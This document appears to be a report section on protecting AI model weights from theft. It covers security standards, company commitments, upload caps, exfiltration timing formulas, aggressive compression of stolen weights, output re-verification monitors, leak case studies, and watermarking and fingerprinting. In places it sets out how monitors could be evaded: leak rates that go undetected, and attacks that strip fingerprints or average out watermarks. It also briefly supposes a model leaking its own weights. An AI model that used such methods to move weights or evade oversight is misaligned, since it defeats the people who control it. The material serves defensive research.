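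American standards bodies have started on the lower levels as well. In July 2026, NIST (2026) held a workshop on AI data-centre security with talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. The same month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft that compares the threats to AI data centres with existing defences. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to a call in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring techniques that work on office networks may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre. Shutting down part of a cluster to contain an intruder is also expensive because it wastes computing time.

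### What the developers promise

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) estimated that most leading companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3 in early 2024. Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, called this an informed guess.

Anthropic has published the most about its own plans. Its 2025 policy defined its current standard, ASL-3, as a high degree of protection against non-state attackers trying to steal weights. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to keep protections at least that strong whatever its competitors do. For more dangerous models, it thinks developers would probably need security close to RAND's SL4. Such a model might stand in for the rare specialists who know how to design new biological weapons, or do the work of a large, top-tier research team. But Anthropic lists SL4 as a recommendation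 for the whole industry and says it can't commit to that level alone.

That is a step back from Anthropic's earlier policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that until February 2026 Anthropic's commitments included SL4, although a footnote allowed it to lower its protections if competitors did not match them. Anthropic argues that a company that slows down alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to promises that the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

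Anthropic has also tried some of the extreme measures on a small scale. In February 2026 it listed, as a candidate project, a mock research environment with isolated networks, to find out how much such security would slow its staff down. In May, when the first phase was due, it moved the deadline to the end of September so that people could work on more ordinary security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). By October Anthropic (2026) had built a prototype and run workloads in it to measure the lost productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the accompanying physical security, and its October update gives no figure for the lost productivity.

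Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, at least a year before the SL5 Task Force's target date for SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, automated AI research will likely come before SL5.

Google and OpenAI had promised less when Nevo, RAND's lead author, reviewed their policies in 2025 for *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. OpenAI's policy did not commit the company to any concrete security measure for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. In China, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, so it no longer has to keep them secret. For such a developer, weight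 security matters only between training a model and releasing it, when the company can still decide not to release it.

Guarding the weights also doesn't guarantee that only authorised people use the model. In the spring of 2026 a few contractors who labelled data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no filter blocking dangerous biology requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, and that nobody took any weights.

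### What the law asks for

Williams and Freund describe the companies' own policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A European code of practice for general-purpose models explains the relevant parts of the AI Act and includes a chapter on safety and security.

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), SB 53 has required developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These duties make it easier to hold a company to its published framework, but they don't strengthen a weak security plan. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026)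 recommended counting the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Incident reports help others prepare for a stolen model if the company notices the theft.

### Can a company keep a file in daily use from a state?

Sceptics point out that states have stolen things that other states badly wanted to protect. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose plans Chinese hackers reached by first breaking into less secure contractors. An AI company also depends on a long chain of suppliers, its weights are in use around the clock on thousands of machines, and an attacker can keep trying for years.

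Some security practitioners doubt that any company would adopt the measures on RAND's list. They expect managers to reject isolation and strict limits on suppliers, then choose weaker measures and call them equivalent. On this view, it makes more sense to prepare for the aftermath of a theft, when defenders would have to rely on controls on compute.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, accepts much of this in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He writes that companies can't protect everything they know from a leading state, since an engineer can remember an idea for a better training method and pass it on in a sentence or two. But he thinks weights are easier to protect because they are very large and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, not even most researchers at the companies that make them. A data centre could therefore let questions and answers through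 while making it very hard to get the weights out. He would also have cables inspected, post guards, and require several people to approve any transfer.

Brundage compares this to the secret keys that secure internet traffic. Billions of people rely on these keys every day, and their owners routinely keep them safe even though some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The comparison supports his point about access, since a key can do its job without anyone seeing it. It fits the engineering less well, because a key is a short number that can stay inside one small device, whereas a large model has to be spread over many powerful chips that do not yet have all the protections SL5 requires.

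He also answers the objection that a thief could train a copy on the model's outputs instead of stealing the weights. He argues that such copies may fall short of the original, so some attackers will still want the weights. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than building an equivalent one, which is a more modest goal than perfect secrecy and roughly what guards have achieved for nuclear weapons.

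The sceptics have the better case that no one can promise to keep a model safe from every state forever. But Brundage is more persuasive about protecting weights first, because a company that can't keep its best ideas secret may still be able to stop a file of several terabytes from leaving a building. A state will attempt fewer thefts if each one takes years and a billion dollars, and the delay is valuable if defenders use the time.

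### The price in research speed

Security costs AI companies money, but Brundage thinks it hurts them more by slowing them down. If fewer people can work with the weights, fewer can contribute, and if teams can't discuss each other's methods, mistakes take longer to find. He considers a measure untenable if it would halve a company's research speed or drive its researchers to a rival. Requiring government clearance for everyone would exclude the many foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. The SL5 ban on interactive coding near the weights would affect daily work.

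Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and pointed to a RAND suggestion that the research needed to reach it might take five years. Both figures are from early 2024.

A company that bears the cost alone falls behind its competitors. Nevo adds that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm if someone steals its model, so it will spend less on security than would be best for everyone. He wants the US government to pay for research that all developers can use, build small secure facilities for running models, and later help construct full data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The small facilities could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training. He thinks developing these tools would not slow research, because companies would not have to use them until they were needed.

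Much of the disagreement about the burden of these measures concerns limits on how much data can leave. A cap on outgoing data disrupts researchers' daily work less than a ban on interactive coding, and it would still work against an attacker who had got past the other defences. In a heated debate, some of RAND's experts thought companies could introduce such caps with little effect on legitimate use, while others expected the caps to severely disrupt normal work and still fail to stop a thief.

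## Experiments on limiting and checking what leaves the data centre

Part of the disagreement over caps on outgoing data is about arithmetic, and since 2024 several groups of researchers have done the calculations and run experiments.

A leading model's servers mostly send out text. Ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes, while the model's weights take up a terabyte or more. If the company limits the outgoing connection to roughly what the answers need, an intruder has to take the weights out a little at a time, which gives the company weeks or months to notice. The physical limit in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies on the same difference in size.

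Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024) describes how far a company might go to prevent exfiltration, which means moving the weights out without permission. The weights would sit in a building with one entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves. The outgoing cables would be physically too slow to carry all the weights in a reasonable time, and several independent devices would count the data sent through the cables. Ideally, the model would send out less data over its whole working life than its weights contain.

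To see whether this was realistic, Redwood Research imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. If each token took 0.1 bits to send, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At one bit per token, they would take up as much as the weights.

Ordinary text takes far more than one bit per token, so the scheme depends on compression. A weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, would run both inside and outside the protected network and predict each answer. Servers inside would then send only the corrections. In a small experiment, this brought answers below one bit per token, but Redwood Research thought reaching 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures. It gave such limits about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply preventing all non-physical theft, and about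 a 60 per cent chance of being a useful line of defence. The scheme best suits a company's strongest model, because cheaper models produce far more text for their size. It doesn't stop an intruder from running the model inside the network.

Anthropic began using limits on outbound traffic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. Its security systems can block unusually heavy traffic from the places that hold weights. The company called the limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time, until it would be very hard to steal the weights before someone noticed. In its full report on the protections, Anthropic described the limits as experimental and as a step towards fully isolated networks, in case those become necessary. To set up the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems.

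### How long a theft would take

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, turned the idea into a formula. They assume that the thief already controls the servers but can't carry anything out of the building. The number of days needed, T, is then

T = effective size of the file ÷ data that can leave unnoticed per day

The effective size is the file's size after the thief has compressed it. Brown and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the original size by a factor c. They define c as the reduction in size, but the formula works only if c is the fraction that remains, such as 1/16 for 16-fold compression.

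If the defender has the same chance p of detecting the thief each day, the thief finishes undetected with a probability of

(1 − p)ᵀ

Suppose the file is one terabyte, one gigabyte a day can leave unnoticed, and the daily chance of detection, p, is 1 per cent. The theft takes 1,000 days and has about a 0.004 per cent chance of success. If the thief can shrink the file 16 times, it takes about 62 days and the chance rises to about 53 per cent. When p is small, the chance of success is close to e^(−pT), where T is the length of the theft in days, so halving the unnoticed flow helps the defender about as much as doubling p. The result also depends heavily on p, which is a guess. If p were 0.1 per cent, even the theft of the uncompressed file would have about a 37 per cent chance of success.

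Brown and colleagues applied the formula to a service like GPT-4, with 3.6 terabytes of weights and 100 million daily users. They set p at 0.1 per cent. Under their assumptions, at most 600 megabytes a day could leave unnoticed if the service sends only text. Stealing the weights would then take 6,000 days, or 188 if the thief compresses them to 1/32 of their size. If every user also receives one image a day, the theft would take 118 days, or less than four with the same compression. They therefore suggest delivering images and speech from separate servers, so that the servers holding the language model send out only text.

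The formula leaves out two things that would help the defender. Moving more data each day should make detection more likely, but the formula keeps p constant. Compressing the weights would also take computation on the company's own servers, which someone might notice.

### How far the weights can shrink

Companies that round their weights to save memory rarely go below 4 bits per weight, because the model must still run quickly and well. A thief doesn't need the compressed file to run, and can rebuild the model later and train it further to repair the damage. Brown and colleagues tested how small the file can get for a thief, using two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

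The researchers compressed, rebuilt and repaired each model, then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects in which guessing scores about 25 per cent. They compared the results with those of AQLM, a leading method for compressing models that must still run efficiently.

| Model and original score | Bits per parameter | Score after compression and repair | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
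| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5 | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, 70.5 | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The main result is that the smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. A model given the same training from random weights scored no better than guessing, so the repaired model's abilities came from the compressed file.

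Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is about 14-fold. The exam score also understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the model's average prediction error (its loss) rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means it gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits, and at 3 bits the new method was no better than AQLM. But the larger model's repair training was only a twentieth as long, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of shorter training.

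Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. This is the most alarming figure but has the least evidence behind it, because they measured only how close the restored weights were to the originals and lacked the resources to test whether the restored model worked. Their suggestion that larger models compress more easily relies on the same measure.

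None of these experiments tested a model anywhere near a trillion parameters, so a defender has to make an assumption. If 1.15 bits per parameter were enough, a trillion parameters would take up 144 gigabytes. A company that stores them at 8 bits has a one-terabyte file, so the thief would shrink it by a factor of seven, not 16. In the earlier example, the theft would take 144 days and have about a 24 per cent chance of success. To bring that below 1 per cent with the same p, the company would have to cut the unnoticed flow to about 0.3 gigabytes a day. The thief would also need chips and data to repair the copy, so a badly damaged one is less useful to someone short of compute.

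Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights themselves harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together, also had limited success. In a test on one layer, the researchers easily undid the rearrangement, but rebuilding a whole model proved much harder. They considered a forensic watermark, which helps to trace a stolen copy, the most promising of their defences.

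### Making the answers smaller

A company can't cap its total outgoing data below what its users need. In the GPT-4 example, 100 million people each receive 30 kilobytes of text a day, for a total of three terabytes, almost the size of the model. A thief could use only a small part of that flow unnoticed, and a tight cap on the total would require smaller answers.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of shrinking model outputs. They compressed real chatbot conversations with a small language model, which works because the predictable parts of a text need almost no data. Training add-ons for particular topics, such as code or creative writing, cut the average result from 18 to 9 per cent of the original size. On competition mathematics problems, asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible brought them down to between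 3 and 4 per cent. Choosing the most compressible of several answers changed accuracy by only a few points.

Their most extreme proposal would let the strongest model send out only yes-or-no answers. A weaker model outside the protected network would draft the reply, put ten questions about its own reasoning to the strong model and then revise the draft. Each answer takes one bit, so the ten answers together need less data than one token of ordinary text.

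The researchers tested this with two of Anthropic's models, the small Haiku and the large Opus, on problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right. With ten answers from Opus, Haiku corrected 23 to 72 per cent of them on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Haiku made much of this gain without Opus. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, it corrected 6.5 per cent by answering its own questions, compared with 7.9 per cent with Opus's answers. On competition mathematics it did better without Opus. The researchers also gave Opus the correct solutions for reference, which no company would have for a customer's question.

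These results give little reason to expect customers to get the strong model's quality through such a narrow connection. The evidence for ordinary compression is better, but even a tenfold reduction would leave about 300 gigabytes a day in the GPT-4 example.

### Checking that an answer came from the model

A company with that much legitimate traffic also has to check what is in it. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose checking the model's answers by generating them again. A language model chooses each token at random, weighted by probability, but the random numbers are computed from a starting value called a seed, so another computer with the same question, weights and seed will nearly always choose the same tokens. If someone has altered an answer to smuggle out other information, it will differ from the regenerated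 one.

The company would log every question, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server would re-run a random sample. Checking a finished answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once. The sample can also be small. If 1 per cent of answers carried stolen data, 460 random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one.

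Even honest answers differ slightly from the re-run, because chips round numbers differently depending on how much other work they are doing. The check scores each token by how plausible it is that rounding caused the difference. Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information that anyone could smuggle out, by any method, in tokens the check would accept. They did this for four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot users.

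For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity remained. With 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, stealing a one-terabyte model would therefore take more than 200 days instead of one. Compressing the model to 1.15 bits per parameter could cut this to as little as 29 days, and a thief facing a 1 per cent daily chance of detection by other means would then succeed about three times in four. The 0.5 per cent is an upper limit, though, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real thieves to achieve much less.

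The rate of false alarms is less clear, because Rinberg and colleagues give the rate per token as below 1 per cent in their summary and as 0.01 per cent in their introduction. If false alarms were spread evenly over answers of 500 tokens, almost every answer would be flagged at a rate of 1 per cent, and about one in twenty at 0.01 per cent.

The method also assumes that the thief can't tamper with the checking server, the logs, the choice of sample or the seeds, and has no other way to get the weights out, such as through the timing of messages. The check doesn't cover a model that gives away its own weights as part of its normal behaviour. Rinberg and colleagues say that the check can't replace other defences.

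Honest variation may also be larger in commercial use than in the laboratory. When the researchers asked OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers branched at about 5 per cent of points, compared with 0.2 per cent for a Llama model they ran themselves. More honest variation would let a thief hide more data in the answers.

By October 2026, Anthropic was running a prototype on its production servers that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored both studies led by Rinberg and the study described next.

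### Adding up evidence over many answers

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) combine evidence from whole answers. A thief who steals the weights slowly might leave too little evidence in any one token, and a company that raises the alarm over single tokens will soon raise false alarms.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues first measure how often an honest server's answers differ from the re-run, and by how much. They then start a running score at 1 and multiply it after each new answer. The factor is above 1 if the answer contains a difference that is unusual for an honest server, and otherwise 1 or slightly less. The factors are set so that an honest server's score doesn't rise on average. An alarm goes off if the score reaches 200, and the chance of an honest server ever reaching it is at most 0.5 per cent, however long the monitoring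 continues. They allow another 0.5 per cent for the risk that they underestimated how often honest answers differ, so the total chance of any false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

The method was tested on four open-weight models against simulated thieves. Some thieves did not know the seed, while others knew it and could imitate honest rounding errors more closely by taking out less data. The table gives the results of 1,000 simulated runs of 250 answers for each setting.

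| Model | Thief without the seed: median answers until the alarm | Thief with the seed: share caught at the slowest, middle and fastest leak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The alarm went off in every run with a thief who lacked the seed and in none of the honest runs. Against thieves who had the seed, the alarm worked well only on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-32B. Honest answers from OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B differ from their re-runs three to four times as often as those from the other two models, which makes theft harder to detect.

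Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the scoring rule of Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token that the rule classed as dangerous. The alarm went off in nearly all honest runs and missed every thief who lacked the seed. Judging the rule by those false alarms is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how a company should combine the scores. An honest run for Llama-3.2-3B contains about 52,000 tokens, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per token would produce about five alarms.

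The 1 per cent guarantee holds only if the company calibrates the method while it knows that the server is honest, and if the kind of questions, the model, the hardware and the software then stay the same. The experiments also handled one request at a time, whereas commercial servers handle many at once, which is the most common cause of rounding differences.

The fastest leak that went unnoticed was about 0.03 bits per token, on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day sends about 250 billion tokens, at roughly four bytes per token, so the leak would come to nearly a gigabyte a day. That is about the rate in the earlier example, where a thief needed 1,000 days to steal an uncompressed terabyte. To reach it, the thief would have to alter every answer the service sends.

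Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that such a leak is still fast enough to steal small secrets. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, and a thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would need only that key to decrypt it. Rinberg and colleagues therefore want companies to protect their backups and the systems that manage the keys, as well as the servers that run the model.

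## Three leaks and what tracing a copy achieves

The experiments on outgoing traffic assume a patient thief inside the data centre, but the best-known leaks of model weights happened in simpler ways. Meta and Mistral each had a model leak because someone with permission to hold it passed it on. Intruders at Fireworks AI reached customers' weights after obtaining the company's own credentials.

### Meta's LLaMA

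Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on February 24, 2023. Instead of publishing the weights, Meta had researchers apply through a form and sent those it approved a link to the files, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. Meta later counted more than 100,000 applications, so even with a low approval rate it would have had to trust many people with the weights.

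On March 3, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the models over BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders share pieces of a file with one another. Another user then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. The four models have about 118 billion parameters in total, which take up about 236 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A good home connection could download that overnight.

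Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face. One targeted llama-dl, a program by Shawn Presser that downloaded the weights. Presser disputed the request, arguing in part that copyright may not cover weights, since a machine produces them. Sites that received a valid request could remove a page, but BitTorrent has no central server to send a request to.

Meta never recovered the leaked files or publicly named the person who leaked them. It never said that the researchers' copies carried individual marks, and without such marks the leaked files would look the same whoever had shared them. Controls on compute could not have made up for this, because volunteers had the smallest model running on a laptop within about a week of the leak.

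In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before handing out the first Llama model. Six weeks later Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. It no longer wanted to control who held the weights, so the leak did it little harm. A leak would have done much more harm to a company that had withheld a model because it was dangerous.

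### Mistral's Miqu

On January 28, 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face without an explanation or a licence, and a link soon appeared on 4chan. People who tried it noticed that it did unusually well on tests and that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral then offered only as a hosted model.

Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on X. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and said the leaked file was a quantised, watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the model by further training Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could quickly start working with a few selected customers.

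Mistral had far fewer holders to consider than Meta, and it knew who they were. Mensch's post shows that the company had traced the copy to one customer within days, but not how. The watermark may have identified the customer, or the customer may have admitted the leak. Mensch did not name the customer or the employee.

Mistral also made no public attempt to get the file back. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting the uploader might consider giving credit, and the files stayed online. Other users converted the quantised files back into a 16-bit format. The conversion could not restore the precision lost in rounding, but it made the model easier to train further.

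### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies and trains customised versions on their data. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. A customer that trains a model there has to trust Fireworks to protect a copy of the weights, including from anyone who could reach it through staff accounts or cloud providers.

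On October 6, 2026, Fireworks noticed that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It began warning customers the next day, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). It then published two bulletins, which *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares. In the first, Fireworks said that the intruder had reached passwords and access keys that some customers had stored for test jobs. It had no evidence at that time that anyone had touched customers' models or training data.

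The second bulletin, on November 9, reported that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and "incomplete model weights." These findings came from investigators Fireworks had hired from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The public learned about the weights more than a month after the break-in was discovered.

Fireworks also disclosed a second break-in. On October 23 attackers breached a cloud provider that hosted its research machines, and the next day they used that access to get into Fireworks' development machines and run their own program. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. The report links the incomplete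 models to the earlier break-in.

The word "incomplete" is ambiguous. 林 translates it as weights with parts missing, while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese summary of the bulletin, translates it as unfinished weights. The difference matters to the owner because a thief can run a model whose training stopped early and train it further, but has much less if parts of the file are missing. Brown and colleagues assume in their study of weight theft that a partial copy is worth far less than a whole one.

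Fireworks has not named the customers whose weights were involved. Among the customers that have published accounts, Uber reported that drivers' licence data was exposed, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported that records of coding sessions were exposed. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the workspace company lost chat transcripts. Notion also ran open-weight models on Fireworks, but anyone could already download those weights.

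Fireworks cancelled and replaced credentials, isolated the affected systems and reported the case to law enforcement. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. 杨 says Fireworks detected the second break-in the day it happened and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25. The evidence suggests the attackers were a criminal group that resells hijacked access to AI models, so the weights may not have been their main target.

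Customers could make many of the stolen secrets useless by replacing them. In *An update on our recent security incident*, Cursor reports that it replaced every exposed credential it found and, as a precaution, all the others in use on its internal systems. Stolen weights cannot be invalidated this way. Notion deleted its data at Fireworks on November 4, which would stop a later intruder from taking it but could not affect copies already made. None of the published accounts mentions the recovery of any weights.

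### Hidden marks in the weights

Provenance tracking means finding out which model a copy comes from and who has had it. One method is to hide a forensic watermark in the weights before sharing them, as Mistral did. Mistral has not described its watermark, but Brown and colleagues published and tested a watermarking method.

Their mark is a message of 128 bits that records when and where a copy was made, down to the data centre or server. They add check bits, which allow a reader to correct some errors, and spread the result over randomly chosen weights in one layer of the model. To write the message they change each chosen weight by a tiny amount,

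γ = 6σ ÷ √R

where σ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer and R is the number of weights chosen. With a million chosen weights, each one moves by only 0.6 per cent of a standard deviation, too little to affect the model's answers noticeably.

To read the mark, the owner needs the secret list of chosen weights and the pattern of pluses and minuses used to change them. The owner multiplies each chosen weight by its sign in the pattern and adds up the results. The weights' original values largely cancel out, leaving a random remainder of around σ√R. The changes now all have the same sign and add up to R × γ, or 6σ√R, so the signal is about six times the size of the noise. To someone without the list, the weights look ordinary.

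Further training changes the weights and could gradually erase the mark. Brown and colleagues therefore calculate the direction in which training on a batch of ordinary text would push the weights, and remove any part of the mark that lies in that direction. The calculation takes a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100 chip, so a company could give every server its own mark.

The researchers fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens at a range of learning rates, which determine how far each training step moves the weights. Fewer than 3 per cent of the stored bits flipped, and the check bits corrected all of them. But the margin was not large, because a code of this type can repair at most seven wrong bits. If the mark contains only the 128 message bits and 64 check bits, seven is about 3.6 per cent, and at an error rate of 3 per cent the message would be unreadable about one time in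 five.

The watermark test covered only fine-tuning, and it used about an eight-hundredth of the training that Brown and colleagues used to repair the smaller of their two compressed models. A thief who compressed and repaired the weights could therefore damage the mark without trying to remove it.

The researchers say they did not test deliberate removal. One obvious attack is to take two copies with different marks and subtract one from the other. This cancels the model and leaves the difference between the marks, which shows the thief where to look. Averaging the copies would also weaken both marks. An intruder who can reach one server can often reach several, so giving every server its own mark could help the thief as well as the investigators.

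### Fingerprints and tests of descent

A watermark is useful only if the investigator has access to the weights. If someone offers a stolen model over the internet, the owner can only send it prompts. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this case. The owner briefly trains the model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt, then later sends that prompt to a suspect model and checks for the reply. In the paper's tests, these fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning.

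An owner has to reveal a secret prompt to prove anything with it, so they need more than one. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) fitted 24,576 such fingerprints into a model with 2 billion parameters without making it noticeably worse (*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*). That is enough to give each customer's copy a different set, which would identify the customer as well as the model.

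Whoever runs the stolen model can attack the fingerprint, though. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and defeated all of them while keeping the models useful. Their attacks exploit how fingerprints differ from normal use. The prompts often look unlike anything a real customer would write, so a host can filter them out. The model also gives the memorised reply with unusually high confidence, so a host can suppress it.

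Other tests look for traces that training leaves anyway, so they need no preparation before the leak. In June 2024 the Chinese developers of MiniCPM, an open-weight model that reads images, accused a group of American students of presenting a copy of it as their own model, Llama 3-V. The developers' best evidence was that Llama 3-V could read characters from ancient bamboo slips, which the MiniCPM team had scanned and labelled itself without publishing the data. The students apologised and withdrew the model.

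Such luck is rare, and a resemblance between models can be hard to interpret. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared how widely the attention weights vary from layer to layer in different models. It found a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, and concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's, which Huawei denied. Without data on how often unrelated models score as high, a correlation like this is weak evidence of copying.

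Researchers have therefore worked on tests with known error rates. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same prompts to the suspect and the supposed parent and count how often they choose the same next token. They then compare the suspect with a set of unrelated models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the parent significantly more often than with the others, they conclude that it descends from the parent.

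*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights directly. Developers start training from random weights, and the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary, so nothing would make unit 5 in one model resemble unit 5 in an unrelated one. A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order. The test measures how well two models line up, then shuffles the units of one many times and checks whether the real order fits better than the shuffled ones. If the models were unrelated, the real order would beat all of 99 shuffled ones 1 per cent of the time.

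A thief could defeat this simple version by shuffling the units, which does not change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues also built a version that matches units by how they respond to text. It withstands shuffling and even the retraining of single layers, but it has no exact guarantee about false alarms.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test a suspect model without its weights. Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. A developer who trained on data in random order and recorded that order can check whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the later passages. An unrelated model's probabilities should not follow that order.

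| Test | What the investigator needs from the suspect | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, watermark | Weights of the marked layer | One layer after light fine-tuning | Whole message recovered |
| Nikolic and colleagues, agreement | Answers only | Over 600 models, up to 4 billion parameters | 5 to 10% of accused models innocent; 10 to 20% of descendants missed |
| Zhu and colleagues, shuffling | All the weights | 210 pairs among 21 models | All related pairs found |
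| Kuditipudi and colleagues, training order | Probabilities it gives to chosen text | Over 40 fine-tuned models, 1 to 12 billion parameters | Chance of a false match at most about 1 in 100 million, except for six models |

The figures for the agreement test would not apply to a large model-sharing site, because the researchers' collection included many descendants and nearly all models on such a site are unrelated to a stolen one. Suppose a site checks 100,000 models, ten of which descend from a stolen model, with a test that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The site would get nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. It could still use the test to choose which models to examine more closely, with a method such as the test of training order, but it should not delete a model based on the first alarm alone.

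None of the tests in the table used a model near the size of the leading ones. They also covered only thieves who adapted a model for ordinary reasons, except for Zhu and colleagues' second version, which allowed for deliberate disguise.

### Signed files and registries

Signing lets honest parties show where a file came from. A publisher computes a hash of each file in the model, a short string that changes if any bit of the file changes, then lists the hashes in one document and signs it with a cryptographic key. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature.

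Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer released a stable tool for signing models in April 2025 through the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It can use Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an identity such as an email account and records it in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry from the log unnoticed. Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its catalogue.

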